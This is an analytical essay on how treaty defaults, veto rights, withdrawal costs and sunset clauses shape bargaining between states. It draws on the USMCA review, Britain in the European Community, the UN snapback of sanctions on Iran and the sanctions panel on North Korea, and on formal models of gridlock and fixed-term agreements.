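At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the refusal in July 2026 threatened Canada and Mexico with less than half the loss that immediate withdrawal would have caused. American losses are discounted too, so the side that would lose more from expiry is still the one with reason to make concessions, but it should be willing to make smaller ones.

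Canada and Mexico also have little reason to make concessions now. The leaders can extend the agreement at any time before it expires, so an offer Canada and Mexico could make in 2026 will still be possible in 2034. If they wait, uncertainty will drive away investment, but they will not lose the agreement.

The long gap between refusal and expiry helps the United States in one respect, because it makes a threat to refuse easier to believe. Such a threat is normally hard to believe from a government that gains from the treaty, but the United States could refuse in July 2026 and keep every benefit of the agreement for another decade. It can do the same at each annual review. However, Canada and Mexico can reasonably doubt that a president would let the agreement end in 2036. Some American industry groups and members of Congress supported the refusal but also wanted to keep the agreement. They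 included the Republican chairman of the House committee responsible for trade, who called a revised USMCA the "gold standard".

Trump may not share that view. On the day of the refusal, Rice (2026) noted in *Greer Works to Salvage North American Trade Deal After Trump Lets Renewal* that Trump had said he was unsure whether he wanted the deal to survive. Such doubts strengthen his bargaining position while he is president, but his term ends in January 2029. Two presidential elections will take place before the agreement expires, and the winner of the 2032 election will be in office when it does.

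### Can Canada and Mexico wait?

Canada and Mexico also have vetoes, which under article 34.3 cover amendments as well as a new term. Canada can refuse a text the United States proposes and keep the existing terms until 2036, unless the United States withdraws. A US deal with Mexico alone would not extend the three-way agreement.

Carney has been willing to wait. In November he said that Canada would accept only a deal that served its interests, and he and Sheinbaum restated their commitment to renewing the agreement. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and Percival reports that they have called ending the trade war with Canada a priority. They cannot extend the USMCA, because the president must confirm the extension. They could pass a bill to remove some tariffs, but Trump could veto it.

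Canada and Mexico have reason to be cautious about expecting a different president to be easier to deal with. Both main candidates in the 2016 US election wanted to renegotiate NAFTA, as Brookings points out. A new administration would also inherit any concessions its predecessor had won and the right to refuse an extension, and it might see no reason to give up that right without getting something in return.

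Waiting also gives Canada time to find other markets, which would reduce its losses if the agreement ended. In February 2026 it announced a deal to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric vehicles a year at a tariff of 6.1 per cent. In November Carney and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to ease restrictions on Canadian pork and seafood and on some Chinese steel and aluminium goods. These deals are small compared with Canada's trade with the United States, but Canada has almost ten years to make more. Mexico is further from reducing its dependence on the United States, which bought about 85 per cent of Mexico's non-oil exports in the first eight months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mexico seeks U.S. steel, auto tariff cuts* (2026).

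### Did the clause or the tariffs move Mexico?

Mexico's concessions can't simply be credited to the American veto, because Mexico would have had much the same reason to negotiate if the USMCA had no end date. The United States had been taxing Mexican cars, steel and aluminium since 2025, before the refusal, and those tariffs hurt immediately. In October, Mexico's economy minister, Marcelo Ebrard, said that Mexico was seeking lower tariffs on these goods in the talks.

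The first Trump administration had already shown that tariffs and threats to withdraw could force the renegotiation of an agreement that had no expiry clause. NAFTA would have continued by default, yet Canada and Mexico agreed to replace it. During the talks, Trump threatened to leave NAFTA and imposed tariffs on Canadian and Mexican steel and aluminium. Lighthizer later called those tariffs "critical to changing the dynamics" of the negotiations, according to the Congressional Research Service. In May 2019, in a dispute over migration and drugs, Trump announced a tariff on all Mexican goods, starting at 5 per cent in June and rising to as much as 25 per cent by October. He suspended it in June, before it took effect, after reaching an agreement with Mexico. The threat of a tariff within days or weeks produced a deal much faster than a 2036 deadline is likely to.

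The different responses of Canada and Mexico also suggest that the clause had a limited effect. Both countries face the same refusal and the same end date, but Mexico made concessions while Canada left the talks and retaliated. The clause alone cannot explain that difference, nor can the tariffs fully explain it, since both countries faced them too. Mexico's greater dependence on the American market and Canadian anger at American demands probably contributed.

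Tariffs also complicate the comparison because they change the USMCA's value to its members. In July Ebrard said that more than 80 per cent of Mexican exports complied with the agreement's rules of origin and would stay exempt from a 10 per cent American tariff, according to Xinhua's *Mexico reports progress in trilateral trade pact review* (2026). That exemption makes the agreement more valuable to Mexico and gives it more reason to make concessions for an extension.

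Other tariffs weaken the American bargaining position, because Canada and Mexico have less reason to make concessions for another 16 years of the agreement if they doubt that it will keep American tariffs down. The agreement has not protected Mexican steel from a 50 per cent tariff, and it only partly protects Mexican cars. In letters attached to the USMCA, the United States promised that any national security tariffs on cars would exempt 2.6 million passenger vehicles a year from each partner. It imposed such tariffs in 2025, with some exceptions for vehicles that met the agreement's rules, and whether they are consistent with its trade commitments is disputed. Canada's chief trade negotiator, Janice Charette, told a parliamentary committee in November that Washington had so far been unwilling to accept full tariff-free trade. Canada was aiming for the lowest possible tariffs on the fewest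 products.

An interim deal would give better evidence of what the veto is worth. If the United States cuts its tariffs in return for Mexican concessions but does not confirm a new term, Mexico will have gained only tariff relief, and the United States could ask for more at the next annual review, in 2027. Baker Pineda (2026) warns in *What Would an Interim U.S.-Mexico Trade Deal Actually Involve?* that whatever Mexico concedes for tariff relief now could later become the baseline for North America.

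## If a treaty continues by default, who can end it and at what cost?

Some treaties let a party leave alone. The United States, for example, could quit the North American trade agreement on six months' notice without the consent of Canada or Mexico, so its choice depends on how much it would lose by leaving. Other arrangements end only by joint decision, so any state whose consent is required can keep them in force. United Nations sanctions often work this way, though the disputes over Iran and North Korea show that a state can still do a lot to oppose a measure it cannot end.

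### What a state loses by withdrawing

The most visible part of a state's exit cost is the notice period, during which it must still comply with the treaty. If compliance costs a state 2 units a year, a three-month notice period, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, costs it 0.5 units, and a two-year period, as in the Washington Naval Treaty, costs it 4. A longer notice period also gives the other parties more time to prepare for the departure or make an offer that prevents it. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

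The Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires a state that leaves to tell the other parties and the UN Security Council which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Nobody has to approve these reasons, so the rule does not stop a determined government. But it brings the withdrawal before a body that can impose sanctions, and it makes leaving awkward for a government that has no crisis to point to.

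A government may also need its parliament's approval to withdraw. In January 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that ministers could not give notice to leave the European Union without an act of Parliament. A month later a South African court struck down the government's notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court because parliament had not approved it, and the government revoked the notice.

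The effect of leaving on a state's reputation is harder to measure. *Exit Costs, Veto Rights, and Integration* (Slapin 2007), a study of bargaining in Europe, separates this effect from the policy the state gets by leaving. Foreign governments, financial markets and companies may shun the state, and voters or industries that wanted to stay may punish its leaders. A state that leaves an organisation can therefore set exactly the policy it wants and still be worse off.

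The other parties may also retaliate. In 2018 the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran responded by breaking the deal's limits step by step, and eventually enriched uranium to 60 per cent purity, compared with the 3.67 per cent the deal allowed. By leaving, the United States also gave up its rights as a participant. When it tried in 2020 to use one of those rights, the power to restore UN sanctions, most members of the Security Council replied that it no longer belonged to the deal.

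### Threatening to leave and threatening to block

Helfer argues that a right to withdraw from a treaty can give a state more influence, whether it leaves or only threatens to. The other parties may change the treaty to keep the state in, or the state may build a rival arrangement with like-minded states. How well this works depends on how much the state would lose by leaving and how much the other parties would lose without it.

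Britain tried both kinds of threat in its first dozen years in the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Harold Wilson became prime minister in 1974, a year after Britain joined, and demanded new terms. His party's manifesto said Britain would not regard the treaties as binding if the talks failed. After months of negotiation, he announced that he had won significant concessions. He urged voters to approve membership in a 1975 referendum, and they did.

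Margaret Thatcher took office in 1979 believing that Britain still paid far too much into the Community's budget. She held up Community business, without threatening to leave, until the other members gave Britain a rebate of 66 per cent in 1984.

Slapin's model explains when each threat should work. Suppose integration runs from 0 (none) to 1. A reluctant state wants 0.3 and a keen one wants 0.9. If the reluctant state has a veto and neither can leave, the keen state can get at most 0.6, because the reluctant state would prefer no integration to anything higher.

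Now suppose the reluctant state can leave but has no guaranteed veto. The keen state can insist on 0.9 or back down to 0.6. If the reluctant state stays, its loss is the distance between the treaty's policy and the one it wants, so it loses 0.6 under a policy of 0.9 and 0.3 under a policy of 0.6. If it leaves, it gets its preferred policy but incurs its exit cost.

| Reluctant state's exit cost | Cost to the keen state if it leaves | Result |
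|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Any | The reluctant state leaves |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | Above 0.3 | Both settle on 0.6 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | Below 0.3 | The keen state lets it go |
| Above 0.6 | Any | The reluctant state accepts 0.9 |

A state gains from threatening to leave only in the second row. In the last row, the reluctant state ends up further from its ideal than if the organisation had never existed. It would do better in an organisation that nobody could leave, because the keen state would then need its consent for every change. A right to leave can therefore weaken a state, because its partners can respond to each objection by inviting it to leave.

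Slapin, drawing on work by Gerald Schneider and Lars-Erik Cederman, recounts that France and Germany called Britain's bluff during the 1978 talks on linking Europe's currencies and said they would go ahead without it. France and Germany used the same threat in the 1980s to make Thatcher accept majority voting on the internal market.

During the dispute over Britain's rebate, some politicians talked of a "two-speed Europe" that would have left Britain on the sidelines. Slapin suggests that France and Germany did not exclude Britain because they wanted to preserve the veto, which they expected to need themselves, Germany over monetary union and France over farm subsidies. This is possible, but Slapin mostly infers what the two governments believed from what they did. A simpler explanation is that the Community was running out of money in 1984 and could not raise the ceiling on its revenue without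 Britain's consent.

A state stuck with a treaty it dislikes may have more leverage over other decisions its partners need than over the treaty itself. Britain's existing budget contributions would have continued without any new decision, so Thatcher could not veto them. Instead, she used her veto over the extra revenue, agreeing to it in exchange for the rebate on those contributions.

A veto threat is also safer to make than a threat to leave, because a government that blocks a decision and gets nothing in return is still a member and can block the next one. A government that has threatened to leave must eventually leave or back down. In 2007 Slapin thought it highly unlikely that any member could credibly threaten to leave the European Union. David Cameron later followed Wilson's example by renegotiating Britain's terms before a referendum in 2016, but he lost the vote.

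### When does a right to withdraw make the default unimportant?

The default matters least when a state would rather have no treaty, can withdraw soon and with few consequences, and no offer would persuade it to stay. Such a state will leave whether the treaty expires by default, in which case it declines to renew, or continues by default, in which case it sends a notice of withdrawal.

A right to withdraw replaces the power to refuse renewal only for states that are prepared to leave. Whether a treaty continues or expires by default therefore still matters for a state that benefits from the treaty but wants better terms, since its partners would not believe a threat to leave. It also matters for a state that would let the treaty expire but would lose too much by withdrawing.

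In a treaty with many parties, a state may even prefer withdrawal to expiry. If it withdraws from a treaty that caps missiles, for example, it can build as many as it wants while the others remain bound, at least until they respond.

### The reverse veto

No state can withdraw from a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. If a resolution has no end date, the Council normally has to pass another one to end it, and any permanent member can veto that one. David Caron called this power to keep a measure in force the *reverse veto* in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993).

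One of Caron's examples is the 1991 Gulf War. In November 1990 the UN Security Council authorised states to use force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, without saying when the authority would end. Once the fighting began, a majority that wanted to stop it would have needed the agreement of the powers that were fighting, and threats of a veto made clear that they would not agree.

Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, writes that after Iraq left Kuwait, the reverse veto allowed the United States to prevent any easing of the sanctions on Iraq. It also preserved the resolutions on the war itself, which the United States cited as a legal justification for invading Iraq in 2003.

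Caron objected that a single power can prolong what the Council authorised jointly. The members who voted for a measure may later decide that it has achieved its purpose or is doing harm, but it continues in all their names because one of them insists. This objection is strong where the insisting state also carries out the measure, as the United States did in Iraq, because that state decides both how to use the authority and how long to keep it.

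There are also arguments for sanctions without an end date. A government under sanctions has less reason to wait them out if it cannot hope to wear down a majority. A permanent member that made concessions to get the sanctions is also partly protected against losing them a year later. Neither point answers Caron's complaint about legitimacy, but they explain why a state that wants a measure to last will resist an end date.

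The sanctions on Southern Rhodesia show one way round a reverse veto. After the territory's white minority government declared independence from Britain, the UN Security Council imposed mandatory sanctions in 1966 and widened them in 1968, with no end date. By December 1979 Britain had negotiated a settlement and a British governor had taken charge. If Britain had waited for the Council, the Soviet Union could have vetoed an end to the sanctions or asked for something in return. Britain declared its own sanctions over on 12 December, arguing that the rebellion they were aimed at had ended. African governments protested that only the Council could end the sanctions, and it did so nine days later, with the Soviet Union abstaining.

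Britain got away with deciding for itself that the sanctions had served their purpose, partly because almost everyone expected them to end soon. But if every state may make that decision for itself, the reverse veto protects only measures that states are still willing to enforce.

### Letting someone else end the measure

The simplest way to remove the reverse veto is to give a measure an end date. In 2001, for example, the Council imposed certain sanctions on Liberia for one year at a time. But every permanent member can then veto renewal, so one of them can end a measure that the other fourteen Council members want. Caron proposed a compromise in which a resolution would set its own voting rule for ending the measure, so that a large majority of the Council could end it and no permanent member could block them.

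Galbraith describes another solution, the *trigger termination*, a clause that lets a named actor end all or part of a resolution without a new vote. Each clause specifies who can act, on what standard, and how long the termination takes. The UN Security Council gave this power to the secretary-general a few times before giving it to individual states in Resolution 2231, which put the 2015 Iran deal into effect.

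| Measure | Who can act | On what standard | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions from the Yugoslav wars, Resolution 1021 (1995) | The secretary-general | Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia have all signed the Dayton peace accords | A fixed period after the report |
| Certain sanctions on the Taliban, Resolution 1267 (1999) | The secretary-general | The Taliban have handed over Osama bin Laden | Once the secretary-general reports it |
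| Relief from sanctions on Iran, Resolution 2231 (2015) | Any state in the nuclear deal | It believes that another has seriously failed to keep its commitments | 30 days |

The first two clauses gave the secretary-general little power, because anyone could see whether the condition had been met. The Iran clause depends instead on what the complaining state believes. Galbraith points out that a loose standard gives the holder more influence over how others carry out a resolution, since they have to take its complaints seriously even if it never acts on them.

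A thirty-day delay between triggering termination and its taking effect leaves time for a last round of talks, but a long delay can have perverse effects. Galbraith imagines a clause that would end an authorisation to use force sixty days after someone triggers it. The states doing the fighting might escalate sharply to finish within that time.

Galbraith thinks such clauses are lawful if they give enough protection against arbitrary use, and that the Iran clause does so "with little room to spare". Galbraith expects most future clauses to need a higher threshold, such as the agreement of two permanent members. A clause that any one state can trigger resembles the exit rule in the Washington Naval Treaty, under which one power's notice ended the limits for every party.

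### How the UN sanctions on Iran came back

The 2015 deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions that the UN Security Council had imposed since 2006. Its Western participants worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China could veto a resolution imposing new sanctions. The negotiators therefore agreed that the Council would vote on whether to continue the relief instead of whether to reimpose sanctions.

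Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains the procedure, known as "snapback". A participant with a complaint first takes it to the deal's dispute process, which has up to 35 days to resolve it. The participant can then notify the Security Council, which must vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If the resolution fails or a permanent member vetoes it, the old sanctions return automatically.

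The reversion point after a notification is therefore a return to sanctions. Russia and China could vote for a resolution to keep the sanctions relief, but their vetoes could not help them, because a veto can only defeat a resolution and they needed this one to pass. Britain, France or the United States could each veto it alone. The United States kept this power after leaving the deal, even though it could no longer start the process, because its veto comes from the UN Charter.

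The right to trigger snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. If nobody had used it by then, the Council would have ended its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue and the old sanctions would have ended permanently. Because the process took 30 days, the last safe date for a notification was about 18 September. Britain, France and Germany wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October, and warned that they would act by the end of August.

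They first used the trigger to bargain, offering to extend Resolution 2231 temporarily if Iran let inspectors back into its nuclear sites, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not take up the offer, and the process ran as follows.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 August | Britain, France and Germany notify the Council of Iran's "significant non-performance" |
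| 8 September | South Korea, as Council president, introduces a resolution to continue the relief |
| 19 September | The resolution fails, with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions |
| 26 September | A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend Resolution 2231 by six months fails by the same vote |
| 27 September | The 30 days end in the evening, New York time, and the sanctions return |
| 18 October | The original end date of Resolution 2231 passes |

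In the first vote, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported continuing the sanctions relief, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The other nine members voted against it, so nobody needed a veto to block it. The default still mattered, because keeping the relief required nine votes in favor. If the Western powers had instead needed a resolution to impose sanctions, the same nine votes would have been enough to pass it unless Russia or China vetoed it.

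Talks continued between the two votes. In early September, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency had agreed on how to resume inspections of nuclear sites, and Russia argued that this met the Europeans' demands. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that France disagreed, citing the lack of actual cooperation and the unknown location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. Sierra Leone and Slovenia wanted precise conditions on any extension. The trigger gave the three European states leverage, but not enough to get the terms they wanted.

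### Was the snapback legal?

Iran, Russia and China say that the sanctions never came back. The Russian ambassador told the Council on 26 September, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Iran argues that the three European states lost their status as participants by breaking their own promises, above all by failing to deliver the economic benefits Iran expected after the United States left. Russia adds that they skipped the deal's dispute process. The three states started that process in January 2020 but then suspended it.

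Britain replied that Resolution 2231 requires only a notification by a participant that believes there has been serious non-performance. The wording supports Britain, since the return of sanctions depends only on the notification and the failed vote. The dispute process is part of the deal, so Russia's objection is stronger under the deal than under the resolution. Iran's argument about lost status resembles the one that succeeded against the United States in 2020, but the United States had announced its withdrawal and the Europeans never did.

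The two sides' positions imply opposite defaults. If the trigger worked, the sanctions continue until the Council ends them, and Britain, France and the United States can each block that with a "reverse veto". If it did not, everything lapsed on 18 October 2025, and Russia and China can each veto any attempt to reimpose sanctions. Each side can keep what it regards as the legal position without persuading the other.

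Most Council members have sided with the Europeans. In March 2026 the United States called a meeting on the work of the revived sanctions committee, and Russia objected that the subject was no longer on the agenda. The Council overruled the objection by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). The vote was procedural, so no member could veto it. The same objection failed by the same margin in June, according to the United Nations.

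Despite those winning votes, the committee had held no meetings by March. It had received nine requests to exempt frozen assets, and each time China and Russia wrote that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions. They also blocked its report, which needs consensus. A state that rejects a legal obligation can therefore refuse to help enforce it, even after a trigger has restored it without a vote.

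The sanctions also did not settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and by September the war had reached a stalemate. Inspectors have been unable to verify the state of Iran's enriched uranium since the strikes of June 2025. The European governments had hoped that threatening to use the snapback clause would bring Iran back to serious talks. It did not, although it would be unfair to blame the clause for all of this.

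### When the sanctions continue but the monitoring lapses

The returning resolutions also revived a panel of experts to investigate violations and report to the Council. The secretary-general proposed members, but the Council must approve them by consensus. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reports that the Council could not agree on anyone for a year, so the panel had no members.

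The panel's mandate was also due to end on 26 September 2026, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The United States proposed extending it by a year. On 17 September, eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the extension.

The sanctions themselves did not depend on that vote. Nor did the committee that oversees them, which has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* noted. In the view of most Council members, then, the sanctions on Iran have two defaults:

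| Part of the Iran sanctions | If the Council takes no decision | What a permanent member can block | Position after September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sanctions | They continue | Ending them | In force, though Russia and China deny it |
| The sanctions committee | It continues | Ending it, or agreeing its reports | In existence, though Russia and China do not recognise it |
| The panel of experts | It ends after its term | Renewing it, or appointing its members | Ended without ever having started work |

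At the General Assembly, Britain's ambassador regretted the loss of the panel and said that the sanctions still bound every state (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026). The United States began pushing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

Russia had already used the same weakness against the North Korea sanctions, whose validity nobody disputed. The Council first imposed them in 2006 over North Korea's nuclear programme, with no expiry date, and Russia voted for them. By 2024 Russia was fighting in Ukraine with North Korean weapons and had good reason to dislike both the sanctions and the reports on who was breaking them. It could not end the sanctions, because the United States, Britain or France would have vetoed the attempt.

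The expert panel, however, needed a new mandate each year. During the renewal talks, Russia asked for an end date on the sanctions themselves, which would have let it veto their continuation too. The other members refused, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. The resolution would have extended the panel's mandate to 30 April 2025, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The panel closed at the end of April 2024, but the sanctions stayed in force.

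Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) quotes the American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, as saying that the vetoes aim "to stifle reporting" on Russia's and China's own activities. Her government is not neutral, but the incentive is clear, because a state that cannot lift sanctions can make them less risky to break by removing the people who would report violations.

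Eleven countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany, set up their own team in October 2024 to monitor sanctions on North Korea, and France has said it will study how to ensure enforcement against Iran. Such a team can publish evidence, but it has no mandate from the Council, and Russia can dismiss it as a group of its opponents. If the Council had created the original panel without an end date, Russia would have needed a resolution to close it, and the United States could have vetoed that. Russia could still have refused to approve new experts, as it later did over Iran.

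## How does the future default change what states will sign today?

A government may reject a measure it wants now because it fears being unable to end it once its interests change. Russia, for example, could not end the sanctions on North Korea after its interests changed. The rule for ending a treaty can therefore determine whether states agree to the treaty in the first place.

### A limit that both states want today

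In this example with invented numbers, states A and B are considering a limit on a weapon. The limit's value to them depends on how dangerous the world is. They cannot pay each other, and without the limit each gets 0.

| | Value of the limit when danger is high | Value when danger is low |
|---|---|---|
| State A | +5 | +1 |
| State B | +2 | −6 |

There are two periods. Danger is high in the first, and is equally likely to be high or low in the second.

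Suppose the limit continues until both states agree to end it. If B signs now, it gains 2 in the first period. In the second period, it gains another 2 if danger is high but loses 6 if danger is low, because A still gains 1 from the limit and will not lift it. B's expected gain from signing now is therefore 2 + ½ × 2 − ½ × 6 = 0. If B refuses now, it can still sign in the second period if danger stays high, so its expected gain is 1. B therefore refuses, although both states would benefit from the limit today.

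Now suppose the limit lapses after the first period unless both states renew it. B gains 2 now and renews only if danger is high, so its expected gain is 2 + ½ × 2 = 3, and it signs.

| Default | B expects if it signs now | B expects if it waits | B's choice | A then expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 0 | 1 | Waits | 2.5 |
| Lapse | 3 | 1 | Signs | 7.5 |

State A wants the limit under all conditions, yet it does better if the treaty has an end date. A continuation default helps such a state when it bargains over an existing treaty, but the state must first get its partner to sign.

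A right to withdraw can serve the same purpose as an end date if the exit cost is low enough. B would sign the permanent limit if the exit cost were below 4. At an exit cost of 5, B would rather not join, although it would still leave in a low-danger period if it were already a member. According to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, a state that expects to grow stronger has a further reason to resist high exit costs.

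The end date looks worse if the limit is worth 8 to A when danger is low, instead of 1. The limit is then worth 8 − 6 = 2 to the two states together even when danger is low, but they lose that 2 because B still declines to renew. If B signed a permanent limit, their expected total would be 11.5, compared with 10.5 under lapse. But B's own payoffs are unchanged, so it would still refuse to sign one unless A could offer it something worth more than 1. If A could pay B, it could also keep the limit in force at renewal by paying between 6 and 8.

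### Why states disagree more often than their interests do

The example is a small version of the model in Dziuda and Loeper's *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2016). Two players choose between the same two options each period. Their preferences shift as conditions change at random, and their interests only partly overlap. Both must agree to switch options, and whatever they choose in one period becomes the fallback in the next.

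Each player therefore weighs the immediate benefit against its future bargaining position. It accepts the option it would not want as a fallback only if the immediate gain exceeds some threshold. The fallback matters only when the two players disagree, so each player wants the fallback that it would prefer in those cases. B might benefit from a limit in most years and still resist it, because B always wants no limit when the two disagree.

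The same reasoning can keep a useless limit in place. Suppose a calm year makes the limit a nuisance to both states. State A may still refuse to lift it, fearing that State B will block its return when danger rises.

Each side's caution increases the other's. If A expects B to block changes, A expects the fallback to last longer and so has more reason to defend the one it prefers. This makes A more obstructive, and B responds by becoming more obstructive too. In a 2011 working paper with the same title, Dziuda and Loeper calculated an example in which both players prefer the same option on average, one strongly and the other only slightly. Their current interests conflict 34 per cent of the time, but they vote for different options 77 per cent of the time.

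Obstruction gets worse the more the players care about the future. The published paper shows that very patient players can reach complete gridlock even if their preferences are almost the same. The model can also have several equilibria, because each player has less reason to obstruct when it expects little obstruction from the other. Both players do best in the equilibrium with the least obstruction.

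Dziuda and Loeper were thinking mainly of legislatures, though they list trade treaties among the applications. Their result depends on the players being unable to compensate each other, so gridlock is probably less severe between states that have many other issues on which to trade concessions.

### The case for a sunset, and who would ask for one

The working paper's remedy is to stop today's choice from determining tomorrow's fallback. If a law always expires and policy returns to a fixed fallback, the players can vote on the law's present merits. Dziuda and Loeper show that if someone chooses the right fixed fallback for each set of conditions, the players do at least as well in total as they would under a fallback that changes with their decisions.

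That is a weaker case for sunsets than it may sound, because the total can rise while one player loses. A single fallback for all conditions may also be wrong much of the time, as "no limit" would be in a world that is usually dangerous. Dziuda and Loeper found that the moving fallback can do better when conditions persist long enough, although its advantage in their example was small. They suggest tying the fallback to circumstances, as some countries tie pensions to inflation or life expectancy. Governments would struggle to tie it to danger, which has no agreed index.

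States will not always choose a sunset, even when it would make them jointly better off. In a 2010 draft, Dziuda and Loeper consider players who first vote on whether to attach a sunset. A has to offer one if B would reject a permanent measure. If B would sign anyway, A vetoes the sunset to secure a better fallback. In the illustration, B would sign a permanent limit if the chance of continued danger were above two thirds. At 80 per cent, A expects 9.2 from a permanent limit and 9 from one with a sunset, so it insists on permanence. B accepts, although it expects only 2.4, compared with 3.6 under a sunset.

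When a permanent measure is too risky and a sunset is unavailable, the parties may deliberately choose an inefficient measure. *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments* (Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues, 2019) shows that a policy that is worse for everyone can win approval because it will be easier to repeal. The paper offers this as one explanation for why American Republicans blocked a carbon tax under Obama and ended up with direct regulation of power plants, which the next administration began repealing. Similarly, a state might prefer an arms limit with burdensome inspections to a well-designed one because it expects its partner will also tire of the inspections once the danger has passed.

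### Longer deals and harder bargaining

In the models so far, the states can sign only one version of the limit. When there are several versions, a long treaty also gives them more reason to fight over the terms. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon models two states choosing between two versions of a deal, one favouring each state. Both states prefer either version to no deal, but each holds out in the hope that the other will give in.

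In one of his examples, a state gets 1 a year from the version it prefers, nothing from the other version, and loses 5 a year while there is no deal. For these payoffs, the average delay in the slowest equilibrium is:

**Average delay in years = 1 / (r × (c1 + c2))**

Here *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future, and c1 and c2 are their yearly losses without a deal. The average delay is one year at a discount rate of 10 per cent and two years at 5 per cent. The winner gets an extra 1 a year for as long as the deal lasts, which is worth 10 today at the higher rate and 20 at the lower one, so more patient states hold out longer. The patience that can delay signing also helps a treaty survive by making it easier to enforce, because the threat of losing future cooperation deters cheating.

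Fearon adds that if the gains from cooperation will last only a limited time, the states should agree sooner, since there is less to win. An end date in a treaty has this effect only if the parties expect to reopen the terms then. If they expect to renew the old text every time, they will bargain over it as hard as if it were permanent. Fearon's model allows only two versions of the deal. States can usually compromise between the two, and he accepts that bargaining theory then gives no clear prediction about delay.

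Fixed terms appear to shorten negotiations, though the evidence leaves some room for doubt. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) studied a random sample of agreements on different subjects. Agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as fixed-term and other short-term agreements. Negotiators may choose fixed terms for simpler subjects, which may partly explain the gap. Bearce and his colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between a quicker bargain and a potentially more durable agreement.

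Trade negotiators can also lower the stakes with an escape clause, which lets a country suspend a promise for a while, accept a penalty such as compensating its partners, and then return to the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that this makes the first bargain easier to reach because its terms no longer fix each side's gains permanently. They consider sunsets and planned renegotiations more burdensome and therefore less common.

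### Fixed terms as a response to uncertainty

Fixed terms are nevertheless common. In the random sample of treaties used in *The Continent of International Law*, a book by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, most agreements have a fixed term, including just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of economic ones.

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos (2001) argues that states would want a limited term followed by renegotiation partly because they may not know how an agreement will divide the gains until they have tried it. Renegotiation lets them adjust the terms to what they have learned. This works less well when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because the parties then learn little about its terms from a few bad years.

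The other reason is that prices, technology or politics may change unpredictably. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) treats a fixed term as insurance against such shocks. She expects states to use it more when uncertainty is high and when they dislike risk, and less when it is burdensome. She has tested the link with uncertainty on 234 agreements and found strong support for it. Separate teams coded the problems that states faced and the clauses they wrote.

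The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee, and the quotas also determined voting power. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that the dispute would have been intractable without an end date. The African states could accept small quotas for a few years, and the members did change the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent under the 1962 agreement to 30.8 per cent under the 1983 agreement.

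The United States, a coffee importer, agreed to police the cartel because it feared that falling prices would destabilise Latin America during the Cold War. Koremenos thinks the United States would probably have refused an indefinite commitment. Like B in the illustration, it wanted the arrangement only while the danger lasted.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term for similar reasons. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, America's European allies demanded this limit because they worried about how the treaty would affect their security and their economies.

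A short-term treaty can still contain a strong commitment. Koremenos points out that the coffee agreements arguably required more of the United States than the permanent convention against racial discrimination, which demanded little change in US behaviour. A government risks little by signing a vague promise that lasts for ever. Negotiators who insist on permanence may get it by accepting weaker obligations.

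### What an end date costs

Every expiry brings another negotiation. Suppose a permanent treaty takes two years to negotiate, while a ten-year treaty takes one year, both now and at each renewal. Over four decades, the permanent treaty needs two years of talks and the series of ten-year treaties needs four. The extra talks require only more effort if the parties finish each renewal before the old term ends, but if they finish late, they have no treaty in force until they agree.

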